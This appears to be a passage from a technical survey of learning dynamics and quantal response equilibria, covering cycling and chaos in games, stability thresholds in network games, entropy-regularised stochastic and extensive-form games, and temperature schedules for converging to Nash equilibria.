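In 1993 the economist James Jordan published a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. Each earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin, and this is also the only QRE at every temperature.

Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, studied stochastic fictitious play in this game. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the frequencies with which the players have shown heads so far. With extreme-value shocks, the expected motion is

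dp₁/dt = σ((4p₂ − 2)/τ) − p₁,

dp₂/dt = σ((4p₃ − 2)/τ) − p₂,

dp₃/dt = σ((2 − 4p₁)/τ) − p₃.

Near the equilibrium, a small change in one player's frequency changes the response of the player watching them by 1/τ times as much, with the sign reversed for player 3. The eigenvalues are therefore −1 + c/τ, where c is any cube root of −1. Two of the roots are 1/2 ± 0.87i, so the largest real part is 1/(2τ) − 1. When τ < 1/2, this is positive and play spirals away from the equilibrium.

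With two players, c is a square root of −1, which has no real part, so the damping keeps the equilibrium stable at every temperature. In a ring of N players with one mismatcher, the equilibrium is unstable when the temperature τ is below cos(π/N), which is 0.71 for four players and 0.81 for five.

Benaïm and Hirsch use a theorem by Robin Pemantle to show that, with random shocks, the frequencies have zero probability of converging to an unstable equilibrium. For three players and shocks with an analytic distribution, they prove that the frequencies approach a cycle with probability one. Swapping the labels of player 2's actions turns the equations into a "competitive" system, in which a rise in one variable never speeds up the growth of another. All paths of such a system approach a two-dimensional surface, and any path that does not approach an equilibrium must approach a closed loop on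 that surface.

They also prove that large enough shocks guarantee convergence. For extreme-value shocks, their condition is τ > 1/2, so the two results leave only τ = 1/2 undecided.

When τ is close to zero, each player's frequency of heads swings between about 0.19 and 0.81. Each new round changes the frequencies less than the one before, so each cycle takes about 18 times as many rounds as the last. A cycle that starts at round 1,000 ends near round 18,000, and the next ends near round 322,000. An observer who watched only a few thousand rounds could easily think play had settled.

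Q-learning dynamics have the same threshold. If all players share one temperature τ, the eigenvalues of these dynamics at a QRE are τ times those of stochastic fictitious play, so their real parts have the same signs.

### Shapley's game

Learning can also fail to settle with only two players if each has three actions and the game is not zero-sum. In a game Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, the row player earns 1 when both choose the same action. The column player earns 1 when their action is one step ahead of the row player's, in the order 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. All other payoffs are zero. Uniform play is again the only QRE at every temperature.

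At that equilibrium, a small change in one player's probabilities changes the other's softmax response by 1/(3τ) times as much. The eigenvalues are −1 + c/(3τ), where c can be any of the four numbers ±1/2 ± 0.87i, so the equilibrium is unstable when τ is below 1/6. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that stochastic fictitious play converges in four other classes of games, but point out that it can fail to converge here.

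At low temperatures, the column player moves one step ahead, the row player catches up, and they continue to cycle through all three actions. At almost every point exactly one of them wins, so together they earn nearly 1 per round. Together they would earn 2/3 at the equilibrium, so both can earn more on average when learning does not settle.

### Chaos in random games

Jordan's and Shapley's games could be rare exceptions. To find out what usually happens in large games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player, drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution and varying the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated.

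The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a model that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments. Each round, a player multiplies every action's score by 1 − α and adds the action's current expected payoff. The player's mixed strategy is then the softmax of β times the scores. If the payoffs stay at v, the scores settle at v/α, so the strategy becomes the softmax of v with temperature α/β, which corresponds to τ.

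Learning converged in some games, cycled in some and was chaotic in others, where tiny differences between starting strategies grew exponentially. In the most irregular case, an action could be very likely for a short time and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Learning was stable in games close to zero-sum when players forgot quickly, and unstable when payoffs were nearly uncorrelated and memories were long. Galla and Farmer could not explain why the most complex chaos appeared at Γ ≈ −0.6.

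They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm. A player could detect a simple cycle in the opponent's behaviour and exploit it, but predicting high-dimensional chaos would take an unrealistic amount of data. This argument applies to players who extrapolate from past play, so a program that knows all the payoffs could still compute a QRE directly.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to as many as five players. They ran each setting from 500 random starting points, for up to 500,000 rounds. They also calculated where stability should end in games with very many actions. For N players with uncorrelated payoffs, learning is stable only if

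τ > s√(e(N − 1)),

where e is 2.718 and s is the standard deviation of the expected payoffs of a player's actions when all opponents play uniformly. The table applies this formula to the sizes of game they simulated. The last column assumes that individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.

| Players | Actions each | Threshold for τ/s | Threshold for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
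| 3 | 12 | 2.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.30 | 0.21 |

The simulations matched the calculation well for two players. With five players and only four actions each, learning remained stable at somewhat lower temperatures than predicted.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players, but that conclusion depends on measuring temperature relative to s. When each player has 12 actions, the threshold for τ itself falls from 0.48 with two players to 0.07 with four. A player's actions all earn nearly the same on average against several opponents who randomise, so less noise is enough to hide the differences.

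At the threshold for stable learning in an N-player game, the logarithms of a player's action probabilities have a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), whatever units the payoffs are measured in. With two players, an action one standard deviation above the middle is 2.7 times as likely as a typical one. With five players it is 1.6 times as likely, and with 101 players only 1.1 times. Players in larger games can therefore learn stably, but only if they stay closer to uniform play.

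Being zero-sum no longer guarantees stability when a game has more than two players. Sanders and colleagues found chaos at low positive temperatures even in zero-sum games (Γ = −1). This fits the earlier observation that adding a bystander can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

### How much exploration is enough?

A high enough temperature makes the Q-learning dynamics converge in any game. But *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) explains that the general guarantee requires a temperature that grows with the number of players. Like the contraction bound for uniqueness, this guarantee allows for every player affecting every other.

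In a network game, players interact only with their neighbours. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, prove that the dynamics converge to a unique QRE if every player's temperature exceeds any one of three thresholds:

- b times the player's number of neighbours, where b is the most that one neighbour can change the payoff of any of the player's actions by switching;
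- δD/2, where D is the largest number of neighbours that anyone has and δ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide;
- δρ(G)/2, if every pair of neighbours plays the same game.

δ and ρ(G), the network's largest eigenvalue, are the same as in the uniqueness condition for networks. If the pairs play different games, δ is the largest δ of any pair. The table applies the conditions to 100 players who each earn 1 for every neighbour they match.

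| Network | b × neighbours | δD/2 | δρ(G)/2 | Actual threshold for a single QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 99 for the centre, 1 for the others | 99 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Everyone connected | 99 | 99 | 99 | 49.5 |

Like the conditions for uniqueness, these conditions depend on the network's connections and not directly on the number of players. They can also require a much higher temperature than necessary. In Jordan's game, the first two require temperatures of 4 and 2, although the true threshold is 1/2. The third does not apply because one pair of players plays a different game from the others.

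Worst-case guarantees must allow for neighbours whose influences all push in the same direction, but with random payoffs these influences partly cancel. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) repeated the random-game analysis for networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours, k. They found that stability depends on k but not on the total number of players. For uncorrelated payoffs, their equations give a threshold proportional to √k, whereas the threshold in the guarantees above is proportional to k.

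Real networks are often irregular, and their designers may control only how densely they connect the players. Leonte and colleagues therefore studied random networks in which each pair is connected with probability c. With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest eigenvalue of such a network is at most

(N − 1)c + √(2(N − 1)c(1 − c)L) + 2L/3, where L = log(2N/ε).

The first term is the expected number of neighbours, but in sparse networks the other two terms can be larger. For 150 players with c = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the expected number of neighbours is 7.5, but the bound is 24.

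Experiments tested ordinary step-by-step Q-learning on networks of up to 200 players, with 50 runs of each setting. In one game, neighbours played a nearly zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors (δ = 0.2), in which ties paid 0.5 to one player and −0.3 to the other. When 5% of pairs were connected, all runs converged at temperatures below 2, even with more than 150 players. The paper's guarantee, τ > δρ(G), would require a temperature τ of about 4.9 for 150 players if ρ(G) were as large as the bound allows. When 75% of pairs were connected, learning could fail with as few as 25 players.

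In another test, 200 players belonged to five communities with different densities of connections. Players in the sparser communities settled at lower temperatures, which suggests that players with few neighbours may need less exploration than others.

### Jumps between equilibria

In coordination games, the difficulty is usually which equilibrium the players reach. Learning converges in potential games, but a coordination game can have several stable QREs at low temperatures. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that, under stochastic fictitious play with shocks that can lead to any combination of actions, play has a positive probability of converging to each stable equilibrium, including those that are worse for everyone.

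In large games, the outcome of learning can depend on the starting point even at high temperatures. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) analyses random games with positively correlated payoffs. It finds that the temperature below which the starting point matters rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. For many players with identical payoffs, this temperature is roughly twice the threshold for zero-sum games with the same number of players.

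When there are several equilibria, a temporary change in τ can have permanent effects. Suppose two players are in a coordination game where matching on heads has a payoff of 1.2 and matching on tails has a payoff of 1. They start near the tails equilibrium at τ = 0.2, then τ rises slowly to 0.42 and falls back. The table gives each player's probability of heads.

| τ | While τ rises | While τ falls |
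|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.979 |
| 0.4 | 0.185 | 0.933 |
| 0.42 | 0.919 | 0.919 |

At about τ = 0.41, the tails equilibrium disappears and the players move quickly to the heads equilibrium. They stay there when τ falls again because the heads equilibrium still exists. Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras analysed such transitions in 2022 using catastrophe theory, the study of how gradual changes in a system's parameters can cause sudden changes in its behaviour.

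Here the jump helps the players, because matching on heads gives them a higher payoff. But the jump depends only on the payoff differences between each player's own actions, so it need not lead to the better outcome. If each player gets an extra 1 whenever the other shows tails, learning follows exactly the same path, because the bonus does not depend on the player's own action. Matching on tails now gives each player 2 and matching on heads still gives 1.2, so the same temporary rise in temperature leaves both worse off.

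### Persistent noise

Noisy payoffs and a fixed step size η keep play from settling even in games where the exact dynamics converge. Lotidis and colleagues estimated how far play strays from equilibrium under follow-the-regularised-leader rules. They note that practitioners often prefer fixed steps because shrinking ones can make an algorithm very slow.

For a strongly monotone game with an interior equilibrium, the paper gives a radius r₀ proportional to √η, where η is the step size, so making the steps four times shorter halves r₀. In the long run, for any r > r₀, play is within distance r of the equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − (r₀/r)² of the time, provided that the ball of radius r around the equilibrium lies inside the strategy space. For example, play is within 2r₀ at least 75% of the time and within 10r₀ at least 99% of the time.

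No such guarantee holds in a two-player zero-sum game without an entropy bonus. In continuous time, if the equilibrium is interior and the noise affects every direction, play has no stable long-run distribution and tends to drift towards the boundary, where players almost abandon some of their actions. This happens even with a regulariser in the update rule, since all the rules in the paper have one.

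An entropy bonus in the payoffs should keep noisy play near the QRE, but the theorems do not quite prove this. They assume that the slopes of the payoffs change at a bounded rate, and the slope of entropy becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero.

Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate averages out the noise in strongly monotone games, but it does not make learning converge in every game. Stochastic fictitious play takes smaller and smaller steps, yet it cycles in Jordan's game whenever τ is below 1/2.

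## What changes in stochastic and hidden-information games?

So far, players have faced the same payoffs every round, whatever they did before. In many games, actions also change the situation, as when a firm spends its cash and has less to compete with next year. In others, such as poker, players take turns without seeing everything that has happened. Entropy regularisation extends to both kinds of game, but there are several ways to define it, and they give different equilibria.

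### Stochastic games

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, moves between a finite number of states. In state s, the players simultaneously choose actions a and b. The row player earns r(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a, b). A payoff t rounds from now is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after each round. A stationary policy assigns each state one mixed strategy, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state.

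For two-player zero-sum games, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a value exists and that stationary policies achieve it. To regularise such a game, let x(a|s) and y(b|s) be the players' policies and define the value of starting in state s as the expected sum

V(s) = E[Σ_t γᵗ(r(s_t, a_t, b_t) − τ log x(a_t|s_t) + τ log y(b_t|s_t))].

The average of −log x(a|s) is the entropy of the row player's mixed strategy in state s. In each round, the row player therefore gains τ times their own entropy and loses τ times the column player's. Both terms accumulate with the same discounting as the payoffs.

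In a one-shot game, subtracting the opponent's bonus doesn't change how either player behaves. In a stochastic game it can, because a player's actions affect which states come next, and the opponent may randomise more in some states than in others. The row player therefore has a reason to steer towards states where the column player randomises less.

### A regularised matrix game in every state

Suppose that we already know the value V(s′) of reaching each state. Choosing a and b in state s is then worth

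A(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a, b)V(s′),

which defines an ordinary matrix game. Let BV be the function that gives each state the regularised value of its matrix game:

(BV)(s) = max over x, min over y, of Σ x(a)y(b)A(a, b) + τS(x) − τS(y).

The regularised Bellman equation is V = BV. With one player, the maximum is τ log Σ exp(v(a)/τ), the function W from the softmax derivation. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this one-player version the soft Bellman equation, and Garrido-Merchán pairs it with QRE.

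The equation has exactly one solution because B is a contraction with factor γ. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, the corresponding entries of A differ by at most γd, since each entry contains γ times an average of these values. The entropy terms are the same in both games, so the regularised payoff from any pair of strategies also differs by at most γd. Taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot increase this difference, so the values B produces differ by at most γd. Applying B repeatedly from any starting point converges to the solution, with an error that falls as γᵗ after t applications.

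*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) proves that this solution is the value of the game. If the row player uses the QRE strategy in every state, this round's regularised payoff plus γ times the next state's value is at least V(s) on average, whatever the column player does. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the row player can guarantee an average total of at least V(s). By the same argument, the column player can keep that total to at most V(s), so neither player gains an advantage by remembering past play.

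The contraction comes from discounting and works even at τ = 0. Entropy makes the policy unique, because each state's matrix game then has exactly one QRE. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) uses the same argument for other regularisers that make the payoffs strongly concave for one player and strongly convex for the other. If players care only about the average value over a random starting state, every state needs a positive chance of being the start, as Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) assume in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Otherwise the policy in a state that play never reaches would be arbitrary.

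### The running game over many rounds

If players repeat the running game with γ = 0.9, there is only one state, so the future adds the same constant to every entry of A. The policies are therefore the one-shot QRE, p = 0.466 and q = 0.311 at τ = 1. Each round is worth 0.315 in original payoffs and 0.071 in bonuses, which is the difference between the players' entropies of 0.691 and 0.620. Dividing the sum by 1 − γ gives a regularised value of 3.87, compared with 3.33 for the original game. Starting from V = 0, applying B repeatedly gives 0.386, 0.734 and so on, and the error shrinks tenfold every 22 applications.

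The future affects the policies when actions change the state. Suppose a match on heads ends the game. At the Nash equilibrium, the value is 1.46, so continuing is worth 0.9 × 1.46 = 1.32. The entries of A are then 3 for a match on heads, 0.32 for a mismatch and 2.32 for a match on tails. Both players now show heads with probability 0.427 instead of 1/3. A match on heads is now less bad for the column player because it ends a game that favours the row player. At τ = 1, the regularised value is 1.50 and the policies are p = 0.495 and q = 0.425.

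In general, let n be the larger of the two players' action counts. For any pair of policies, each round's net bonus lies between −τ log n and τ log n, so all the discounted bonuses together change the value by at most

τ log n/(1 − γ).

This bound holds for every pair of policies, so it also holds for the minimum and maximum over policies, and therefore for the value of the game. In the repeated running game, the bound is 6.93 but the gap is only 0.53, because the two players' bonuses nearly cancel. Zeng and colleagues state one version of the bound without the factor 1/(1 − γ). That version cannot be right, because at γ = 0.99 the gap in this game is 5.3, while the largest gap possible under their version would be 0.69.

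### Algorithms and their rates

Cen and colleagues use the contraction to build an algorithm with two loops. The inner loop runs the predictive or optimistic update on every state's matrix game, starting from uniform strategies. The outer loop uses the resulting strategies to revise the values, which gives new matrix games. If each inner loop leaves an error of ε in the values, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), because each revision multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds at most ε.

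For payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ ≤ 1, the total number of updates is of order

(log n + 1/τ)/(1 − γ)²,

multiplied by the square of a logarithm that depends on the desired accuracy. The number of states does not appear, although each update has to cover all of them. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 100 times larger. The outer loop needs roughly ten times as many revisions, and the matrix games can have payoffs ten times as large, which forces the inner loop to take shorter steps. In a test with 100 randomly generated states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99, higher temperatures gave faster convergence, as the bound predicts.

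Zeng and colleagues analyse a simpler method in which the players take turns adjusting their policies by gradient steps, with no inner loop. A player's total payoff is not concave in their policy, because changing the policy also changes how often the game visits each state, so standard convergence proofs do not apply. But with entropy regularisation, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times what the player could gain by switching to a best response. A player therefore can't get stuck at a policy where the gradient is zero but a best response would do better.

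That constant is proportional to τ and to the square of the smallest action probability in the policy. If an action's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the guaranteed slope can become very small even when the player is far from a best response. Zeng and colleagues control this problem and prove exponential convergence to the QRE at a fixed temperature.

Both papers also cover the original game. Cen and colleagues keep the temperature fixed at a small enough value and reach an exploitability of ε in about 1/((1 − γ)³ε) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zeng and colleagues lower the temperature τ during learning and prove that the error of the last iterate falls as k^(−1/3) after k steps, so halving it takes eight times as many steps. They infer a rate no better than k^(−1/10.5) from an earlier analysis of the same method without entropy, and that rate holds only for the average policy.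 At that rate, halving the error would take about 1,400 times as many steps.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Without the zero-sum condition, a state's matrix game may have several QREs with different payoffs, so the operator B is no longer uniquely defined. A stationary equilibrium still exists. The proof uses a map that takes everyone's policies, computes the long-run payoff of each player's actions in each state, and replaces every policy with the softmax of those payoffs. Because γ is below one, the long-run payoffs vary continuously with the policies, so the map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, as in one-shot games. The argument works whether or not the long-run payoffs include future bonuses.

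*Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) defines such equilibria for general quantal responses and proves that one exists in every finite discounted stochastic game. *EvoQRE* (2026) uses the logit version to model road traffic, but wrongly states that each policy approaches the uniform distribution over the best actions as τ goes to zero. In the running game, both actions are best in the limit, but the players show heads with probability 1/3.

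*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that a "perfect" equilibrium always exists at τ = 0, meaning one where no player can gain by deviating in any state, including states that players rarely reach.

Uniqueness is harder to guarantee than in one-shot games because future payoffs increase the incentive to coordinate. In the coordination game where each player earns 1 for matching, the one-shot version has a single QRE at τ = 1. If the game instead repeats until the players mismatch, with γ = 0.9 and softmax applied to the original long-run payoffs, there are at least five. Both players choose heads with probability 0.5 in one, 0.287 in another and 0.713 in a third. In the other two, they almost always choose the same side, so a match is worth nearly 10 instead of 1 and a temperature of 1 has little effect.

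### Adding risk aversion

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) states that even coarse correlated equilibria, which satisfy a weaker definition of equilibrium, are intractable to compute in discounted general-sum stochastic games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal can coordinate the players, and no player would gain by ignoring it altogether. The paper instead assumes that players are risk-averse as well as noisy, which leads to the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

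Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a standard form of this risk aversion. The player imagines an adversary who can replace the opponent's strategy y with another strategy z, at a cost of KL(z‖y)/κ, where κ measures risk aversion. Let u(x, b) be the payoff of the mixed strategy x against action b. Solving the adversary's problem leaves the player maximising

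−(1/κ) log Σ y(b) exp(−κu(x, b)) + τS(x).

As κ goes to zero, the first term becomes the ordinary expected payoff. Suppose both players in the running game toss a fair coin. The row player earns 1 on average if the column player shows heads and 0 if they show tails. The row player's overall average is 0.5, but their risk-adjusted payoff is 0.38 at κ = 1 and 0.14 at κ = 5. If the row player instead shows heads one time in three, they earn 1/3 on average against either action, so risk aversion does not reduce their payoff.

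Enough risk aversion can remove multiple equilibria. The one-shot coordination game has three QREs at τ = 0.4, where the players show heads with probability 0.145, 0.5 or 0.855. When κ is at least 0.4, only the equilibrium at 0.5 remains. This makes the equilibrium easier to compute but worse for the players, whose average payoff is 0.5 there, compared with 0.75 at either of the other two. The risk-averse equilibrium is unique only with enough noise or risk aversion, although Gonzales and colleagues call it "unique by construction". At τ = 0.4 and κ = 0.2, there are still three equilibria.

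In a stochastic game, a unique equilibrium in each state does not by itself make the Bellman operator a contraction. A small change in future values changes both the player's payoffs and the opponent's strategy, and both affect the value of the state. The 2025 paper therefore proves contraction only for discount factors below a limit, which depends on how strongly monotone the games become under risk aversion and noise. Under these conditions, its version of Q-learning converges in any two-player game, whatever the payoffs. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses risk-averse Bellman operators in an algorithm that learns both a policy and its value. Both papers model risk from the opponent's behaviour, while Gonzales and colleagues also include risk from random state transitions.

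Gonzales and colleagues consider games with too many states to list, where the learner estimates long-run payoffs from a fixed set of features. They define regret as the sum, over all episodes, of the most any player could gain by deviating in the regularised game. After K episodes, this regret is at most of order √K, plus errors from approximating the risk and the equilibria. A higher temperature loosens the bound because the bonuses widen the range of possible values.

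A more practical benefit is stability when the estimates contain errors. Suppose that matching on heads gives a payoff of 1, matching on tails gives α, and an algorithm always selects the Nash equilibrium with the higher payoff. If its estimate of α moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the players switch completely from heads to tails. With enough noise and risk aversion, the regularised policies change by at most a constant times the error. In tests on coordination tasks, the method performed about as well as Nash-based methods when the trained agents played each other, and much more reliably with unfamiliar partners.

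### Whole plans or separate decisions

An extensive-form game represents moves over time as a tree. Positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must use the same mixed strategy at all of them. A complete plan specifies what the player would do at every information set they could reach given their own earlier choices.

Entropy regularisation can apply to the choice of a whole plan or to each decision separately. Sokota and colleagues call the equilibrium in whole plans a "QRE" and the equilibrium in separate decisions an "agent QRE". The name comes from treating each decision as if it belonged to a different agent, who applies softmax to the expected payoffs from that point on.

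Suppose the row player can leave before the running game starts, in which case both players earn 0. If the row player stays, the column player sees this but not which side of the coin the row player shows. The table compares four definitions at τ = 1.

| Definition | Row stays | Row shows heads, after staying | Column shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE in whole plans | 0.735 | 0.494 | 0.330 |
| Agent QRE | 0.578 | 0.466 | 0.311 |
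| Separate decisions, counting the player's own future bonuses | 0.732 | 0.466 | 0.311 |
| Separate decisions, counting both players' future bonuses, as in the zero-sum stochastic game | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.311 |

In the whole-plan version, the row player chooses between leaving, staying with heads and staying with tails. Two of the three plans involve staying, which makes staying more likely. In an agent QRE, the row player compares leaving with the expected payoff of 0.315 from staying, so having two coin choices later does not in itself make staying more likely.

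The column player's behaviour differs for another reason. When the column player chooses a whole plan, the expected payoff includes the cases where the row player leaves and the plan makes no difference. This shrinks the payoff gap between heads and tails to 0.735 of its full size, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.36. In an agent QRE, the column player chooses knowing that the row player has stayed, so the gap keeps its full size.

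This effect can be large for rare events. Suppose a poker player receives a certain card one time in 100, and one action then earns 1 more than the other. In an agent QRE with τ = 0.1, a player with that card chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 times. If the player instead chooses among whole plans, the gap in expected payoff shrinks to 0.01, and a player with that card chooses the worse action 47.5% of the time.

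### Dilated entropy

Listing whole plans is impractical in all but the smallest games. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, give the example of one-card poker, where each player has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, pure strategies. They avoid this list by using dilated entropy, which is

Σ_I w(I)S(x_I),

where x_I is the player's mixed strategy at information set I, and w(I) is the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there. The weight ignores chance and the opponents' choices. In the example above, the row player's dilated entropy is the entropy of the choice to stay or leave, plus 0.735 times the entropy of the choice of coin. This is 0.578 + 0.735 × 0.693 = 1.087, exactly the entropy of the distribution over the three plans.

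Ling and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games where players remember their own past moves and observations, regularising with dilated entropy always gives the same behaviour as the QRE over whole plans. Their proof works up from the bottom of the game tree, merging each group of later decisions into a single choice between plans until only whole plans remain. Where a player could face any of several decisions, such as after different cards, softmax over plans makes the choices independent, so their entropies add.

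The calculation uses the sequence form, which has one variable for each action at each information set. Each variable is the probability that the player makes all of their own choices up to and including that action. The expected payoff is linear in each player's variables, and the number of variables is at most the size of the tree. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for a modified logit QRE whose limits rule out more of the implausible equilibria.

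Dilated entropy is also strongly concave in these variables. Sokota and colleagues use this to show that finding the QRE is a strongly monotone problem, so a two-player zero-sum game has only one QRE in whole plans at each temperature. Magnetic mirror descent then converges to it exponentially fast. The step-size limit is the same as before if L is the largest entry of the sequence-form payoff matrix.

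One can also run the same update separately at each information set, using the expected payoffs from that point on. This version is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a uniform magnet its fixed points are agent QREs. Sokota and colleagues found that it converged to agent QREs in their tests, but their theorem does not cover it.

### Agent QRE in the centipede game

Economists usually prefer the agent version for describing people. In a game where players see all previous moves, one can compute it by working backwards from the last decision. Goeree and colleagues do this for a four-stage centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of some money or pass. Passing doubles both amounts but gives the other player the chance to take the larger one. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes immediately.

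The response function is the power-law version of Luce's ratio rule, because under softmax the doubling payoffs would make players much more precise at later stages. With a power of 1.16, the last player takes with probability 1/(1 + (160/320)^1.16) = 0.69. This probability determines the third-stage player's expected payoff from passing, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage. The table shows the deciding player's payoffs in cents.

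| Stage | Payoff from taking | Expected payoff from passing | Predicted rate of taking | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 164 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 80 | 185 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 160 | 253 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 320 | 160 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The model correctly predicts that players rarely take the money at first and take it more often near the end. Passing early is worthwhile because later players are likely to pass too, sometimes by mistake. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* found that a logit version could explain behaviour in this experiment that researchers had previously attributed to altruism. But the fit is poor at stage 3, where people took the money 64% of the time and the model predicts 37%.

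Noisy players reach every decision with positive probability, so Bayes' rule always determines what they should believe about moves they did not see. As the noise goes to zero, agent QREs converge to sequential equilibria, in which every choice is optimal given the player's beliefs, even at decisions that equilibrium play never reaches.

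## How can a learner get from a regularised equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium?

At a QRE, a player with n actions may still gain up to τ log n by switching strategy. A learner who wants a Nash equilibrium can use a very low temperature from the start, lower the temperature during learning, or keep it fixed and move the reference policy. All three can work in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, a program can follow the QREs as the temperature falls, but no known method is fast in every game.

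### Fixing a low temperature

To guarantee an exploitability of at most ε, Cen and colleagues set

τ = ε/(4(log m + log n)),

where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. The entropy terms then account for at most half of ε. The players run the predictive or optimistic update until their exploitability in the regularised game is below the other half. This takes a number of rounds of order L/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the largest payoff in absolute value.

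In the running game, the formula gives τ = 0.0018 for ε = 0.01, and the predictive update takes at most about 49,000 rounds. For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 650,000 rounds. These figures are pessimistic, because the exploitability of a QRE in this game is only about 0.46τ at low temperatures. A temperature of 0.02 would therefore be low enough for ε = 0.01, but a learner would have to know the game's solution to choose it.

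Without the entropy bonus, the same update converges much faster here. Near the Nash equilibrium it reduces the divergence by about 5% per round, so it needs roughly 200 rounds to bring exploitability from 1 to 0.01. The advantage of regularisation is that its guarantee holds in every zero-sum game. Earlier last-iterate proofs for the unregularised optimistic update assumed a unique Nash equilibrium, and their rates depend on where that equilibrium lies.

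*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) works out this dependence for games with a single, interior equilibrium. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the proportion by which the divergence falls each round can be as small as order exp(−1/δ), which is about 0.05 for δ = 1/3 and about two billionths for δ = 0.05. This is because an action with equilibrium probability δ contributes only about δ log(δ/p) to the divergence when a player uses it with probability p. Play that starts from the uniform strategy can therefore reach values of p as low as exp(−c/δ), for some constant c, without the divergence rising. At such values, softmax hardly reacts to changes in the scores, and looking ahead corrects almost nothing.

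The guarantee also depends on how error is measured. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, in two-by-two games, the best of the first T strategies has an exploitability of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the equilibrium is. No such bound exists for that strategy's divergence from equilibrium.

Averaging, like adding entropy, can give a rate that holds in every zero-sum game. Cai and colleagues have each player run the optimistic update in private and play the average of its private strategies so far. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover the payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy by subtracting last round's payoffs from this round's, with suitable weights. The strategies played then have an exploitability of order log n/T after T rounds. This bound holds at every round, whereas with a fixed temperature the learner must choose ε in advance and converges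 only to the QRE.

### Lowering the temperature

A learner who lowers τ gradually does not have to choose ε in advance. But the entropy bonus also damps the cycling, so if τ falls too quickly, the players keep cycling. Near the Nash equilibrium of the running game, in continuous time, the size of the cycle shrinks by a factor of exp(−∫τ dt). If τ = 1/(1 + t)², the integral never exceeds 1, so the cycle never shrinks below 37% of its initial size. If τ = 1/(1 + t), the cycle shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + t), as does the distance between the QRE and the Nash equilibrium. Lowering τ more slowly damps the cycle faster but leaves the QRE further from the Nash equilibrium.

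Algorithms that respond to the opponent's previous strategy must reduce τ more slowly. Their step size has to fall in proportion to τ, so the damping per round is of order τ². For the total damping to grow without bound, τ can fall no faster than about 1/√k after k rounds. Algorithms that look ahead avoid this restriction because their steps need not shrink.

Proved rates for falling temperatures are slower than these local calculations suggest. Cai and colleagues cite a schedule that gives exploitability of order T^(−1/4) at every round T. Zeng and colleagues get an error of order k^(−1/3) in stochastic games with a continuously falling temperature. They also analyse a version with stages, in which the players learn at one temperature τ for a while, then multiply it by a constant below one. Once τ is below 1, each stage takes a number of steps proportional to 1/τ³, so reaching an error of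 ε takes of order 1/ε³ steps in total.

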